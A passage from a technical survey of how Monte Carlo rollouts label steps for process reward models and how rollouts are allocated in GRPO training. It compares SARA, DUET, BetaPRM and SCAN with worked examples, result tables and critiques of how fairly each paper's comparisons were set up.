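A simple way to avoid this is to use the first batch only to decide how many more rollouts to draw, and compute the label from the later ones, but that wastes the first batch. Alternatively, a developer can weight each label in the training loss by its number of rollouts. This works because, among steps with the same p, total successes divided by total rollouts still converges to p under any such stopping rule. Ma and colleagues give every label the same weight.

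Hard labels don't have this problem. The first success determines the label, so the program can stop there and get the same label as it would from all eight rollouts. This takes two rollouts on average at p = 0.5 and about four at p = 0.2. The saving in time is smaller than the saving in rollouts, because hardware can generate eight rollouts in parallel, whereas drawing them one by one means each must finish before the next starts.

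Ma and colleagues trained a PRM on about 200,000 examples and compared it with published PRMs. When it chose among answers by Llama-3.2-3B, accuracy on MATH-500 was 59.9 percent, compared with 56.6 for a PRM trained on human labels and 53.8 for one trained on Math-Shepherd. But their training problems came from MATH-500 and GSM8K, so the PRM had seen the test problems. On Olympiad problems, which were not in the training set, the three scores were 13.9, 12.3 and 12.0. The PRMs also differ in their training solutions and base models, and the main experiments include no PRM trained on the same problems with a fixed number of rollouts, so we can't tell from them how much the adaptive sampling contributed.

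Even perfect adaptive sampling would help mainly with predicting the completer's success rate, p. Adaptive sampling uses the most rollouts on steps where p is near 0.5. If such a step is correct, the sampling error after eight rollouts is already much smaller than the systematic error.

### Choosing which problems get rollouts

During reinforcement learning, the same idea applies to whole problems. GRPO learns nothing from a group of answers that are all correct or all wrong, so dynamic sampling draws full groups for extra problems and discards the uninformative groups. Nomand, Voss and colleagues (2026), in *Early Verdicts, Better Budgets*, try to recognise those groups earlier. The methods in this family reduce noise in the policy update but leave individual rewards unchanged.

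The SARA method starts with two answers per problem. Once a group contains both a correct and a wrong answer, SARA expands it to eight answers. If the first n answers are all correct or all wrong, SARA calculates the chance that the full group would still be mixed. With a flat Beta prior, that chance is (8−n)/9, which is 67 percent after two answers, 56 percent after three and 44 percent after four. SARA moves on to a new problem when the chance falls below 45 percent, which happens after four identical results.

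| Method, with a 1.5-billion-parameter model | Average on five mathematics tests | Rollouts (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO, eight answers for every problem | 46.5 | 0.15 |
| DPS, which predicts useful problems from past results | 53.1 | 0.15 |
| SARA | 53.3 | 0.49 |
| Dynamic sampling | 54.0 | 0.63 |
| SARA and DPS together | 54.9 | 0.21 |

SARA used 22 percent fewer rollouts than dynamic sampling but was slightly less accurate. DPS matched SARA with less than a third of the rollouts. Nomand and colleagues got the best result by using DPS to choose the problems and SARA to check them. They trained every method for the same 300 steps, so plain GRPO had a much smaller budget than SARA.

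Early stopping shifts the policy's training towards problems of medium difficulty. A problem that the policy solves 10 percent of the time produces a mixed group of eight answers 57 percent of the time, but SARA keeps the problem only 34 percent of the time. For a problem with a 50 percent success rate, the figures are 99 and 88 percent. The kept groups also overstate the success rate. When the true rate is 10 percent, about 20 percent of the answers in them are correct, compared with 18 percent in ordinary mixed groups.

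*Spend Your Rollouts Where It Counts* (Kim, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses a fixed trial. In its smallest setting, it draws eight answers for each of 384 problems, keeps up to 128 problems with a trial success rate between 12.5 and 75 percent, and draws eight more answers for each. It then trains on all 16 answers, including the eight used for selection. If a problem with a true success rate of 10 percent is selected, its trial answers are correct 18 percent of the time on average and its new answers 10 percent, for a combined rate of 14 percent. Training on only the new answers would remove this bias but discard half the data.

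Kim and colleagues found that ordinary GRPO needed 1.5 to 1.9 times as many rollouts as their method to reach the same accuracy with 64 or 128 answers per problem. With 16 answers, it needed only 1.0 to 1.4 times as many. A trial of eight answers is larger relative to a group of 16.

DUET combines this kind of allocation with a rule for cutting answers short. Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *DUET*, start from a classical result on sampling. If the updates from a problem's answers have spread σ and an answer has average length L, the total variance for a fixed number of tokens is smallest when

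number of answers ∝ σ/√L

For example, suppose two problems have answers of equal length, with standard deviations of 0.5 and 0.1. Sampling eight answers to each gives a total variance of 0.0325, while sampling 13 to the first and three to the second gives 0.0226. An equal split would need about 23 answers in total, rather than 16, to match that variance. The program estimates the standard deviations from earlier passes through the data.

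The second rule ends an answer shortly after a final result appears. If no result has appeared by the length at which 80 percent of answers normally finish, the program usually abandons the attempt. Dropping all such attempts would bias training towards problems that the policy solves quickly, so the program lets a random 5 percent continue and gives each 20 times the usual weight, so that on average they represent the whole group. The large weights add variance, and the proof that the correction is unbiased doesn't fully cover GRPO's normalised advantages.

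Hu and colleagues compared methods at equal budgets, and also tested each half of DUET separately. These are the results for Qwen3-1.7B with half the usual budget:

| Method | MATH-500 | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 56.4 | 75.8 |
| Allocation only | 61.7 | 84.1 |
| Early stopping only | 61.3 | 82.1 |
| Both | 62.1 | 84.0 |

DUET with half the budget also beat full-budget GRPO, which scored 56.8 on MATH-500, and training ran 2.5 times as fast. With a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, the advantage mostly disappeared. Half-budget DUET scored 44.5 on MATH-500, against 44.4 for full-budget GRPO, and scored 2.9 points lower on GSM8K.

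The Qwen results are good evidence that the method saves computation, but weaker evidence that it does so by reducing noise. Early stopping produced nearly as large a gain as allocation, although it doesn't average out noise. Doubling DUET's budget also didn't raise its MATH-500 score. Both rules favour short answers, and the median answer fell to about 330 tokens, compared with 511 under GRPO. Shorter answers may explain part of the gain.

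### Keeping the success count

A soft label doesn't record how many rollouts were used to compute it. In *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability*, Li and colleagues train a PRM, BetaPRM, on the rollout counts. For each step, BetaPRM predicts a Beta distribution over p with parameters α and β. The mean, α/(α+β), is the step's score, and the distribution's width indicates how reliable that score is.

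Training makes the observed counts as probable as possible. Under the predicted distribution, the probability of s successes in K rollouts is

C(K, s) × B(α+s, β+K−s) / B(α, β)

Here C(K, s) is the number of ways to arrange s successes among K rollouts, and B is the Beta function, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. The loss is the negative logarithm of this Beta-binomial likelihood.

The loss gives large samples more weight than small ones. Suppose a PRM predicts a very narrow distribution around 0.7 for a step whose soft label is 0.875. If the label comes from seven successes in eight, the loss is 0.69 higher than for a prediction of 0.875. If it comes from 56 in 64, the loss is 5.5 higher. Squared loss on the fraction would be the same in both cases.

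The width also reflects variation in p among steps that the PRM can't tell apart. Suppose there are two sets of steps, and the PRM can't distinguish the steps within each set. In the first set every step has p = 0.5, while in the second half have p = 0.1 and half have p = 0.9. A PRM trained on soft labels learns a score of 0.5 for both sets. BetaPRM can learn a narrow distribution for the first and one with peaks near 0 and 1 for the second, because the success counts in the second set vary far more than they would from rollout sampling alone. This requires at least two rollouts per step, since with only one, both sets produce successes about half the time.

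Li and colleagues use the reliability estimate to allocate computation when a policy answers questions. Their search stops once it finds a high-scoring solution whose score is reliable, and it uses more computation on partial solutions whose scores are uncertain. This approach needs no rollouts beyond those used to produce the soft labels. It keeps the PRM from fitting rough estimates as if they were exact, but it doesn't make the counts less noisy.

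A narrow distribution can still be centered on the wrong value. If a completer repairs a certain kind of mistake in almost every rollout, the PRM will learn a high and apparently reliable score for that mistake. *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* (2026) treats the PRM's uncertainty and the policy's uncertainty as separate problems. Its method updates a belief about each step according to reliability, then calibrates that belief conservatively. The paper reports consistent improvements on reasoning problems with images.

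### Correcting the labels

The last group of methods changes labels that are probably wrong, whereas consensus filtering discards them. Ding and colleagues based SCAN on their finding that errors depend on how well the completer can solve the question. They first sample 64 or 128 full answers to each question to measure the completer's success rate. If that rate is high, they add solutions with correct answers directly to the training set. They run rollouts at every step only for solutions with wrong answers.

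SCAN then adjusts the labels near the apparent error, the first step from which all eight rollouts fail. It divides the soft labels of the two steps before the apparent error by the completer's success rate on the question, capping the result at 1. Earlier steps get hard labels. In this invented example, the completer solves the question 60 percent of the time and the real mistake is in step 4.

| Step | Soft label | Hard label | SCAN label |
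|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.625 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.375 | 1 | 0.63 |
| 4 (the mistake) | 0.125 | 1 | 0.21 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Hard labeling marks step 4 as correct because one rollout repaired the mistake. SCAN gives step 4 a score of 0.21, and it doesn't lower the scores of steps 1 and 2, which are correct, just because the question is difficult.

The division addresses systematic error but increases sampling error. For step 3, the soft label has a standard error of about 0.17, and dividing by 0.6 raises it to 0.29. The corrections that Cai and colleagues propose for unreliable verifiers also increase sampling error.

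A PRM trained on 101,000 SCAN examples from a 1.5-billion-parameter completer scored 56.8 on ProcessBench, compared with 56.5 for a PRM trained on human labels. Adding 97,000 examples from two larger completers raised the score to 59.1. Ding and colleagues report that producing the small completer's labels took 6 percent of the computation of ordinary Monte Carlo labelling.

The SCAN paper also reports an improvement from 19.9 to 59.1, but 19.9 is the base model's score as a judge, without any PRM training, so the difference doesn't measure the effect of removing noise. In the ablations, which are more relevant, the PRM soon overfitted without the corrections, and both parts of the labelling rule helped. On hard problems, the corrected labels still fall well short of human labels. The best SCAN model accepted 48 percent of correct OlympiadBench solutions, compared with 87 percent for the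 PRM trained on human labels.

Xie and colleagues address repaired mistakes directly, by counting rollouts that openly correct the step as failures. In the printer problem, this would count the one rollout that redid the faulty subtraction as a failure, and correctly change that step's hard label from 1 to 0. The method uses the same rollouts, but a language model has to read them.

Their full method, which also changes how the PRM learns from noisy labels, raised F1 by up to 27 points over PRMs trained on uncorrected labels.

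### Which error each method treats

| Method | Error it treats | Computation in the main comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Compound sampling | Sampling error | Same rollouts |
| OmegaPRM | Cost per label; fewer chances of a false negative | Same budget for counting labels |
| Adaptive Monte Carlo search | Sampling error | Not matched |
| SARA | Noise in the policy update | Same number of training steps, different numbers of rollouts |
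| Pilot trials (Kim and colleagues) | Noise in the policy update | Rollouts needed for the same accuracy |
| DUET | Noise in the policy update | Same budget, and half |
| BetaPRM | The PRM's trust in noisy labels | Needs no extra rollouts |
| SCAN | Mainly systematic error | Not matched |
| Counting repairs as failures | Systematic error | Same rollouts, plus a language model to read them |
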